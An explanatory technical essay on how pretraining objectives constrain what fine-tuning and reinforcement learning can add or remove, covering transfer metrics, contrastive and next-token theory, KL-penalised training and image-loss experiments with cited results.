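# How pretraining objectives limit what later training can add or remove

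## Pretraining, later training, and how one can limit the other

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage in training most modern AI models. Developers give a neural network a broad task, such as predicting the next word of a text or filling in the hidden parts of an image, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it does the task well. They then train the same network further for its intended use, usually on much less data. This later training starts from the pretrained weights. Researchers disagree about whether it can add new abilities and delete old ones, or whether it mostly brings out what the model could already do.

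Suppose a film website wants to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and its staff have labelled 2,000 reviews by hand. A network with random weights would have to learn both English and the sorting task from those 2,000 reviews. So the website would normally adapt a network already trained to predict the next word on a large part of the web. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, describes this two-stage life cycle as the normal one for deep learning applications. The approach assumes that a network can't predict how a review continues without learning something about whether the reviewer liked the film. That assumption seems reasonable for film reviews, but it is weaker when the later task depends on something the pretraining task gave the network no reason to keep.

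### The stages of a language model

A chat assistant is trained in more than two stages. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because its developers released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word pieces) of web pages, academic papers and similar text. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third stage uses 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents, so that the model can handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. The model imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then undergoes reinforcement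 learning, in which it produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

The boundaries between these stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between the other two that mixes specialised data with general data and is shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. The Olmo 3 team put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A skill that appears quickly in post-training may therefore be one that the model already practised in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues warn that in the extreme case where midtraining data contains the test questions, reinforcement learning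 with meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as reinforcement learning with correct ones.

Companies also use post-training for much of the work of making a model honest or getting it to refuse dangerous requests, so the alignment of current assistants depends heavily on the shorter stage. If that stage only makes good conduct more likely and doesn't remove the alternatives, a little further training or an unusual situation might bring them back. Dangerous skills raise the same worry. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a model's latent skill, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information. One proposed response is to change pretraining to improve the model's alignment prior, which is how likely the base model is to behave well in the role of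 an assistant before any post-training.

### What pretraining rewards

The pretraining objective is the quantity that the first stage of training optimises. It is usually a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. In next-token prediction, also called causal language modelling, the model might see "The plot drags, but I loved every" and assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. If that token was "minute", the loss is one bit if the model gave it a probability of a half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter.

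Masked prediction hides parts of the input and trains the model to restore them from the rest, so the model can use context on both sides of a gap. The gaps are patches in images and stretches of the signal in time series such as temperature or traffic records.

Contrastive learning trains a model to tell matching inputs from non-matching ones, rather than to reproduce the input. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and training pulls together the representations of matching inputs (such as two crops of one photograph) while pushing the others apart. What the model learns therefore depends on which inputs count as matching. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (Major, Razmadze and Shavit, 2026) used a related method that added noise to one of two matching versions of a signal. A model that must represent both versions alike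 learns to disregard fast, noise-like variation. That helps if the variation comes from a faulty sensor, but presumably hurts if the later task is to detect the fault.

### Three ways of using a pretrained model

The film website could prompt the model without changing its weights. It would add a phrase to the review, as in "I love this film. Overall, it was a ___ film", and classify the review by the word the model puts in the gap. "Good" would count as favourable. Results can vary considerably with the wording of the prompt.

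The website could also train a linear probe, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and uses the model's internal representations of each review as features. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Because the probe can do so little by itself, a good score means that the features already contain the answer in an easily readable form. A bad score is harder to interpret, since the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

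Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights as it trains on the labelled reviews. It usually gives the best results when there are enough labels. (LoRA, a popular lighter version, keeps the original weights and trains a small add-on, typically less than 1% of their number.) Full fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the pretrained weights are, while a probe measures what can be read from them without changing them. The two can rank the same methods differently. When Major and colleagues compared seven pretraining methods on nine classification datasets, LeJEPA came first on five datasets under linear probing but on only two after full fine-tuning.

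### Measuring whether pretraining helped

A high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that pretraining deserves the credit. For that one needs a control, which Major and colleagues build into their definition of transfer gain:

$$\Delta = s\,\big[\,M(\text{pretrained}) - M(\text{control})\,\big]$$

$M$ is the score on the later task. The sign $s$ is $+1$ when higher scores are better and $-1$ when lower scores are better, so a positive gain always means pretraining helped. The control has the same architecture, size and training budget, but no pretraining. For a linear probe, the control is a frozen network with random weights. For full fine-tuning, it is the same network trained from scratch on the later task.

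To take an example with invented numbers, if the website's fine-tuned model sorts 91% of reviews correctly and the from-scratch control sorts 84% correctly, the transfer gain is 7 percentage points. If a pretrained forecasting model ends with an error of 0.42 and its control with 0.40, the gain is −(0.42 − 0.40) = −0.02. This is negative transfer, which means the model would have done better without pretraining.

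Papers differ on the sign of negative transfer and on what they compare against. The survey by Jiang and colleagues defines the "negative transfer gap" as a difference in errors, which is positive when pretraining does harm. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "negative transfer" for harm done by some part of what a model learned in pretraining, and compares against ordinary fine-tuning. When a one-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on school mathematics and made to unlearn its own answers to dentistry questions along the way, its accuracy rose by about a tenth, from a base of 19.7%. This doesn't show that the model would have done better without pretraining. Image researchers separately measure objective mismatch, in which getting better at the pretraining task makes a model worse, or no better, at the later one.

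Pretraining's benefit can also be measured by the effective data transferred, which is how much more task data the same network would need to reach a given loss without pretraining. If the website's pretrained model reaches some loss after 2,000 labelled reviews, and the same network trained from scratch would need 50,000, the effective data transferred is 48,000 reviews.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, introduced this measure by pretraining models on English text and fine-tuning them on Python code. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth roughly a thousand times the fine-tuning data, or some 300 million characters. While Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted their results:

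$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_T$ is the effective data transferred, $D_F$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $N$ the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the exponent on $D_F$ ($\alpha$) was 0.18 and the exponent on $N$ ($\beta$) was 0.38. Ten times as much Python data therefore multiplies $D_T$ by only about 1.5, while a model ten times larger multiplies it by about 2.4. So pretraining matters most relative to fine-tuning data when fine-tuning data is scarce.

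With plenty of Python data, however, small models with about a million parameters ended up worse with pretraining than without it, and even more data did not eliminate the disadvantage. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the weights settle into a state from which they adapt poorly. They did little tuning in this regime and acknowledge that large models may behave differently.

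Transfer gain and effective data transferred can make the same experiment look quite different. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained a small language model to forecast time series and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. After 128 training steps, the forecast error was 49.5 with language pretraining and 151.8 without, a large gain. By step 4,096 the errors were similar, so pretraining had saved a good deal of training but had little effect on the final error.

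### What "limit" can mean

The claim that pretraining limits later training can mean that the model lacks the needed information. A model whose pretraining text held no Finnish can't judge Finnish reviews, however it is prompted, and needs Finnish data. It is harder to establish that a behaviour is absent, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore proposes a practical test based on "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Eliciting a behaviour means bringing out one that is already in the set, while instilling one means adding it. Because the set depends on the budget, a claim that a model "can't" do something is incomplete without a description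 of how much sampling, search and training was tried.

An ability may also be present in a pretrained model but hard to reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty as the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score, where the program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. On a test of school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. The smaller base model SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes of added information to reach its best score on the same test. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist, and the post-training data included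 training material for this very test, which probably exaggerates the drop in program length. In the experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a network with random weights never got past 1.1%, while the base model reached 67.6%, so pretraining clearly supplied something that the added programs could not.

The claim may also be that later training can change the behaviour, but only with a lot of data or compute. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) quantifies one case by fitting a formula for the loss on new data. The formula includes a "transfer gap", a term that remains however much pretraining the model has had. Fine-tuning data still lowers the loss, so the gap increases the data needed but doesn't prevent the model from learning. The amount of data or compute matters just as much for removing behaviour. For safety, removing a behaviour means deleting it so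 that a little further training doesn't bring it back, and training that only suppresses it doesn't achieve this.

Donoway and colleagues observe that a model with a latent ability and a model without it often can't be distinguished by behaviour alone, since both may get the same score before any further training. They propose measuring how much a model has to absorb from the training data. To do this, they compare how well the model predicts each training answer when it first sees it with how well the finished model predicts unseen answers, and add up the differences over the training examples. A model may need very little data to show a latent ability, but it has to learn a new one from the data.

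### Loss, data and architecture

A pretraining recipe combines an objective, a body of data and a network architecture. If an experiment changes two of these at once, researchers can't tell which one mattered. Major and colleagues object that new methods for time series often come with their own specialised networks, which leaves it unclear whether the objective caused the improvement. They therefore ran all seven methods on one architecture, with the same data splits and training budgets.

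Hernandez and colleagues instead changed only the data and kept next-token prediction as the loss throughout. When they replaced half of the English pretraining text with code in languages other than Python, the constant $k$ in their formula rose about elevenfold, while $\alpha$ fell from 0.18 to 0.096. The models therefore started with a much larger advantage on Python, but that advantage shrank faster as they trained on more Python.

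This matters a great deal for language models, because next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting whatever the text contains. The formula for the loss is the same on a chemistry textbook and on a forum full of insults, but a model that gets good at predicting the forum has learned to produce insults. Studies of vision, speech and time series mostly change the loss, while most alignment studies keep next-token prediction and change the text. An image experiment in which one loss discards colour and another keeps it is good evidence that pretraining can leave later training short of information. It is only weak evidence about whether removing violent stories from the pretraining text would make an assistant gentler. Testing that requires an experiment that holds the loss fixed and changes the stories.

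## What theory says about objectives and later training

When a pretraining loss causes a model to discard colour, information theory can set an exact limit on what anyone can later do with the model's features. Few other results in this area are as exact. Most give conditions under which pretraining will help, but leave open what happens when those conditions fail.

### When the features lack the answer

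Suppose each picture in a dataset shows a circle or a square, in red or blue. Shape and colour are independent, and each value is equally common. A contrastive objective treats two pictures as matching when they have the same shape, whatever their colours. An encoder (the part of a network that turns an input into features) can do this task perfectly by outputting 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. A classifier later trained to predict colour from that output alone will be right half the time.

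A cleverer classifier can't improve on this, because of the data-processing inequality. If features $Z$ depend only on the input $X$, then for any quantity $Y$ that one might want to predict,

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The picture contains one bit about its colour, but the feature contains none, and neither does anything computed from it. A deep network on top of the frozen encoder therefore does no better than a linear probe. An encoder can also lose only part of the information. If the features recorded colour but got it wrong in a random quarter of pictures, they would contain about 0.19 bits about colour, and the best possible accuracy would be 75%.

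An encoder trained with this objective can lose colour information, but it doesn't have to. An encoder that records both shape and colour can match shapes just as well, as long as the comparison ignores the colour part.

Full fine-tuning avoids the limit because it changes the encoder, which still receives the raw picture. The new features are a new function of $X$, which contains the full bit about colour. If the software turned pictures grey before they reached the network, fine-tuning wouldn't help either. However, the network now has to learn about colour from the labelled examples alone. That is easy for red and blue but harder for a subtle property, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. The survey by Jiang and colleagues describes evidence that pretraining reduces the number of parameters that must be adjusted to nearly solve a new task. This may be why a few thousand labels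 can be enough for a network with hundreds of millions of weights. The reduction is presumably smaller for a property that pretraining left out.

### What contrastive learning keeps

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran a realistic version of the shape-and-colour case. They made videos of handwritten digits drifting across photographs, and trained an encoder to match the early frames of each video to a later image that shared only the properties they chose. They then froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers on its features. There were ten kinds of digit and ten kinds of background, so guessing either one gives an error of 90%.

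| What matching inputs shared | Digit error | Background error | Error in locating the digit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| No contrastive stage (trained on labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

When the inputs shared only the digit, the background was almost unreadable from the features, and vice versa. The row for all three is more surprising, because the digit was now useful for matching, yet the features were as bad for recognising it as when only the background was shared. Tian and colleagues suspect that the background alone was enough to solve the matching task, so the encoder learned little else. An encoder can therefore fail to learn information even when the objective allows it to. However, the features may still contain some information that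 these linear probes can't read.

Their theory assumes a "minimal sufficient" encoder, which keeps everything that one matching input reveals about the other and nothing more. For such an encoder, the ideal matching inputs share exactly what the later task needs. Real encoders probably aren't minimal, since the digit error in the position row is well below 90% even though the matching images had unrelated digits. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) also questions the assumption that matching inputs share nearly all the information relevant to later tasks. It proposes training the features to retain more of the input, in case a later task needs information that the matching inputs don't share.

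Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, proved a guarantee for frozen features. They assume that the data come from hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree", and that two inputs match when they come from the same class. For the average task of telling two of these classes apart,

$$L_{\text{task}} \le \frac{L_{\text{contrastive}} - q}{1-q} + \text{sampling error}$$

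where $q$ is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same. With 100 equally common classes, $q$ is 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 0.20 guarantees a task loss of at most about 0.19 plus the sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled data grow. The proof compares two classifiers. During pretraining, a single random member of each class serves as the reference point for that class. In the later task, the average of the whole class can take its place, and because the loss is convex this can only lower it.

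The guarantee depends on the later task using the same hidden classes as pretraining. In the toy case those classes are circles and squares, so the theorem doesn't cover telling red from blue. The guarantee can also be weak for tasks it does cover. Arora and colleagues construct a two-class example in which one encoder separates the classes perfectly and a second maps every input to the same point. The second encoder has the lower contrastive loss, because the first one's features also have a large component unrelated to the classes.

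In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, accuracy depended heavily on the later task. A linear classifier on contrastive features was right 93.2% of the time when choosing between two categories and 36.9% of the time when choosing among all 100. With features from ordinary training on labels, even a simpler classifier reached 69.9% on the 100-way task.

### Why predicting the next word helps with other tasks

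The equivalent question for language models is why a network that predicts words can also judge film reviews. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) starts from the fact that only the true distribution of next words, in every context that the text contains, minimises the next-word loss. A perfect model must therefore reflect everything that affects which word comes next. This includes the reviewer's verdict, which is why the film website could sort its reviews by prompting alone.

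They call a classification task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. Their main bound is

$$L_{\text{task}} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the loss of the best such classifier whose weights are no larger than $B$, and $\epsilon$ is how far the model's next-word loss is above the minimum. The coefficient $\gamma$ is roughly the share of the pretraining text that looks like the task's text. Because of the square root, halving the second term requires cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter of its value.

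The bound can be too loose to be useful. With invented values of $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.001$, the second term is about 4.5, while a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of only 1 under a standard measure. The value of 4.5 is for the worst case, in which all the model's prediction errors fall on film reviews. If the errors are spread evenly over the text, the effective $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the term falls to about 0.14.

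Experiments support the basic idea. A linear probe on frozen features from the early language model GPT-2 classified 87.5% of sentences from film reviews correctly, compared with 91.4% after full fine-tuning. A classifier that used only the model's probabilities for 30 or fewer relevant words reached 82.6%. But many properties of a text, such as whether it has an even number of letters, barely affect how it continues. For these properties, $\tau$ is large and the theorem gives no guarantee.

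Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that average prediction loss can be a poor guide when the task is to write a whole answer. They study Best-of-N, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It works only if the model gives good answers enough probability for one to appear among the samples. Their measure, the coverage profile, is the share of answers from the target distribution to which the model assigns a probability at least $N$ times lower than the target distribution does. They prove that a small coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

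Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, even for long answers. The proof is about coverage of the pretraining data, so they have to assume that good answers to the later task appear reasonably often in that data.

### The same loss with different transfer

All these bounds measure how well pretraining went by its loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) show in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that this isn't enough. They generated text from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest achievable loss for masked prediction (3.196), and trained networks until their loss was close to that minimum. The later task was to identify hidden grammatical categories from the networks' frozen features.

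A normally trained network with 235 million parameters had a pretraining loss of 3.204 and an accuracy of 89.9% after transfer. Researchers trained another network of the same size with an extra term designed to make transfer worse without affecting the loss. Its loss was 3.206, but its accuracy was only 83.1%. A lookup table whose features were the exact correct probabilities for the missing word had the lowest possible loss and an accuracy of 71.2%. Saunshi and colleagues' theory uses these same probabilities as features, so it can't fully explain why real networks transfer as well as they do.

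Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights move slightly. They prove, under some regularity conditions, that the noise in ordinary training pushes the weights towards flatter solutions among networks with the same minimal loss. The normal network was less than half as sharp as the spoiled one and scored 55.7% against 50.2% on another task from the same grammar. The proof that flatter solutions transfer better covers only a one-layer network on strings of matched brackets. Reaching the minimum loss on real text was also computationally infeasible, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that networks with equal loss will transfer equally well.

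### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can recover information that the frozen features lack, but it can also spoil features that were already right. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network made of two linear layers, which are an encoder and a "head" that turns features into predictions. Fine-tuning changes the encoder only in directions along which the fine-tuning inputs vary, whereas a change to the head affects every input.

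A small example shows the problem. The right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained encoder has a single feature that already equals $x_1 + x_2$. The head multiplies this feature by a number $v$, which starts at zero. In all the fine-tuning examples, $x_2$ is zero. A linear probe learns $v = 1$ and is then right for every input. Full fine-tuning adjusts $v$ and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ together. With very small steps, it ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and a weight on $x_1$ of about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network fits all its examples. But the weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, so for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ the network outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

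Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts at random or at zero, the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid the damage. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning does better than a probe because it can correct small faults in the features.

Deep networks behaved similarly in the image experiments. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar kinds of images and linear probing 82.9%, but on ten sets of unfamiliar images fine-tuning fell to 59.3% and probing only to 66.2%. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything gave 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory, because the encoder needs to change less when the head is already good. Fine-tuning still did better than probing on the two test sets that closely imitated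 the training images, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer. The argument therefore applies when the features are good and the new inputs are quite different.

### The starting model as a price

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

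$$J(\pi) = R(\pi) - \beta\,D(\pi), \qquad D(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the average reward of the model's responses, weighted by their probability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The model would then give the same response every time, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want.

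The penalised problem has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y|x)$ to zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x) + 1\big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into one constant gives

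$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The prior also works like a price. Divide the possible responses to a prompt into bad and good, and suppose that every good response earns $\Delta$ more reward than every bad one. The constant $Z$ cancels when one takes the odds of bad to good, so training multiplies those odds by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. To bring the rate of bad responses down from $p$ to $p'$, the reward gap has to be

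$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}\right]$$

Cutting a behaviour from 45% to 1% takes a gap of about 4.39$\beta$, while cutting it from 9% to 1% takes about 2.28$\beta$. Both starting rates come from an experiment that varied the pretraining data. The gap that brings the 45% model down to 1% would bring the 9% model down to about 0.12%.

This is only an illustration, because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum and real rewards vary within each group. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, which matters when 45% is an average across prompts. If the model misbehaves 90% of the time on half the prompts and never on the others, a gap of 4.39$\beta$ reduces the rate to 10% on the first half, or 5% overall.

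If the starting model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the formula keeps it at zero whatever the reward. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash* that language models don't assign zero probabilities in normal use, because the function that produces the probabilities gives every permitted token a positive value. But a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and raising it to even odds would take a reward advantage of about 230$\beta$ over the alternatives.

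Another limit is that the training algorithm learns only from responses it samples. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of containing a success. The exact solution to the training objective would favour the successful response, but training would probably never sample that response. Training on easier problems could still make it more likely, because all responses depend on the same weights.

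### What the theorems leave open

The guarantees from Arora and Saunshi and their colleagues apply to frozen features. They give sufficient conditions, so pretraining may still help a great deal on tasks that don't meet them. Saunshi and colleagues wanted to cover fine-tuning too, but said the obstacle was the lack of a good theory of deep learning. Kumar and colleagues let all the weights change, but their proof is for linear networks, and they warn about inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

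The penalised-reward formula restricts training only as much as developers choose. A smaller $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for departing from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, where all the probability goes to the highest-rewarded responses that the starting model could produce at all. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers has no such penalty. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the new examples, whatever the model did before, by the same argument that Saunshi and colleagues use for pretraining. Given enough data, capacity and training, these theorems don't rule out a complete change of behaviour on the kinds of prompt that the examples cover.

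They don't establish how much data that takes, or what the model will do on prompts the examples don't cover. One account, which treats training as data compression, does predict that lightly trained models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, but it too is about amounts of training. All of this is hard to quantify for a real assistant. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the coverage profile in general, because it depends on the data's true distribution, which is unknown.

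## Image models: how the training loss affects later tasks

Image models are well suited to testing how much a pretraining loss matters, because researchers can change the loss while keeping the network and the photographs the same. In such experiments, frozen features often differ greatly between losses. Full fine-tuning removes most of the difference, but some can remain.

### Nine losses on the same photographs

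In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with each of nine losses on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They tuned the settings for each loss, then trained the network with it eight times from different random weights.

The usual loss for this task is softmax cross-entropy, the same loss as in next-token prediction but applied to categories instead of tokens. Six of the alternatives adjust it. Label smoothing trains the network to leave a little probability for wrong categories, and dropout randomly switches off some of the final features during training. Another alternative penalises large weights in the last layer, and a fourth penalises large category scores. Logit normalisation rescales the scores to a fixed overall size, and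 cosine softmax compares only the directions of the image's features and the category's weights. The other two alternatives replace softmax. Sigmoid loss treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, while squared error pushes the correct category's score towards a fixed target and the others towards zero.

The later tasks used eight other image datasets: one each of food, birds, cars, pets, flowers and scenes, and two of small everyday images. The team fine-tuned three of the pretrained networks per loss, choosing the settings separately for each loss and dataset.

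| Pretraining loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear probe | Pets, linear probe | Cars, fine-tuned | Scenes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 91.2% | 63.6% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 63.5% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 63.9% |
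| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 58.3% |
| Last-layer weight penalty | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 64.5% |
| Score penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 63.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 56.9% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

All the alternatives except squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by small but statistically reliable margins. The ranking is almost reversed in the probe results. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell 196 kinds of car apart, softmax features score 60.3%, squared-error features 15.3%, and cosine softmax features 36.7%, even though cosine softmax was joint best on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning removes nearly all of this difference on cars, with softmax reaching 91.3% and squared error 91.4%.

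Differences in how well the frozen features worked on these tasks can be attributed to the loss, because the photographs, labels and architecture were the same for every loss and repeated runs of one loss differed little. The result also held with a second architecture, Inception v3, where probe accuracy on cars fell from 64.4% with softmax to 18.8% with squared error. But all of these tasks test recognition. An image classifier has no counterpart to an assistant's honesty or willingness to refuse dangerous requests, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether pretraining limits such dispositions.

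### Why higher accuracy went with worse features

Kornblith and colleagues trace the trade-off to class separation, which measures how tightly a network's features group images of the same category:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the features of two images from the same category, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average for two images from any categories. With softmax, $R^2$ is 0.349, so the features of two images from the same category are on average about 65% as far apart as those of two images in general, compared with about 16% with squared error.

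Grouping the representations of each ImageNet category tightly makes the categories easier to tell apart, but it shrinks the differences within each category. A network that represents all sports cars almost identically retains little information for telling one car model from another.

Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average probe accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Nine losses is a small sample for a correlation, so the team also varied the temperature setting of cosine softmax. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. At the lowest temperature, 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was only 74.9%, but probe accuracy on cars was 62.9%, better than with ordinary softmax.

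High separation can also help when the later task shares categories with pretraining. When the researchers trained new classifiers for the original 1,000 categories on 40,000 images that the networks hadn't seen, high-separation features did better than softmax features. On the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet categories, several of the alternative losses slightly beat softmax.

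### Where in the network the losses differ

To find out why the choice of loss has little visible effect after fine-tuning, Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer, checking whether two networks treated the same pairs of images as similar. Networks trained with different losses agreed closely through roughly the first two-thirds of their layers and diverged only in the last third. Fine-tuning changes those late layers most. It changes the early layers less, but they were already similar, so little difference between the networks remains.

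Fine-tuning didn't hide the effect of the pretraining loss on every dataset. On SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene, networks pretrained with cosine softmax reached 56.9% accuracy after fine-tuning and those with logit normalisation 58.3%, against 63.4% for softmax. The gap may have remained because fine-tuning improved little on the probe here, even for softmax (from 62.0% to 63.4%), so weak starting features had less chance to recover. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because networks pretrained with squared error improved from 39.9% to 61.0% on the same scenes. A shortage of data isn't an obvious explanation either, since SUN397 has nearly 20,000 training images and the flowers dataset has about 2,000.

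A network can also have good features that are hard to detect from its last layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image and video model from Meta, trained contrastively to match pictures with captions. Its best features for tasks such as answering questions about an image or locating objects were in the middle layers rather than at the output, and Meta used further training to draw them out. A poor probe score at the last layer may therefore mean only that the useful features are in an earlier layer, in which case later training only has to elicit the ability.

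### When more pretraining makes features worse

To detect objective mismatch, researchers have to test the features at many points during pretraining. Stuhr and Brauer (2022), in *Don't miss the mismatch*, save the network after successive epochs (passes over the data), freeze each saved version and train a new classifier on its features. If $m_i$ is the loss of the classifier trained on version $i$, their measure is

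$$\text{mismatch}_i = 100 \times \frac{m_i - \min_{j \le i} m_j}{m_1 - m_b}$$

The numerator is the classifier's current loss minus the lowest loss so far. In the denominator, $m_1$ is the classifier's loss with an untrained network and $m_b$ is its lowest loss at any point, so their difference is the most that pretraining ever helped. In a hypothetical example where the classifier's loss starts at 2.0, falls to 1.5 and then rises to 1.6, the mismatch is 20%, meaning that continued pretraining has undone a fifth of its benefit. The measurement stops once the pretraining loss on held-out images no longer improves, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the cause.

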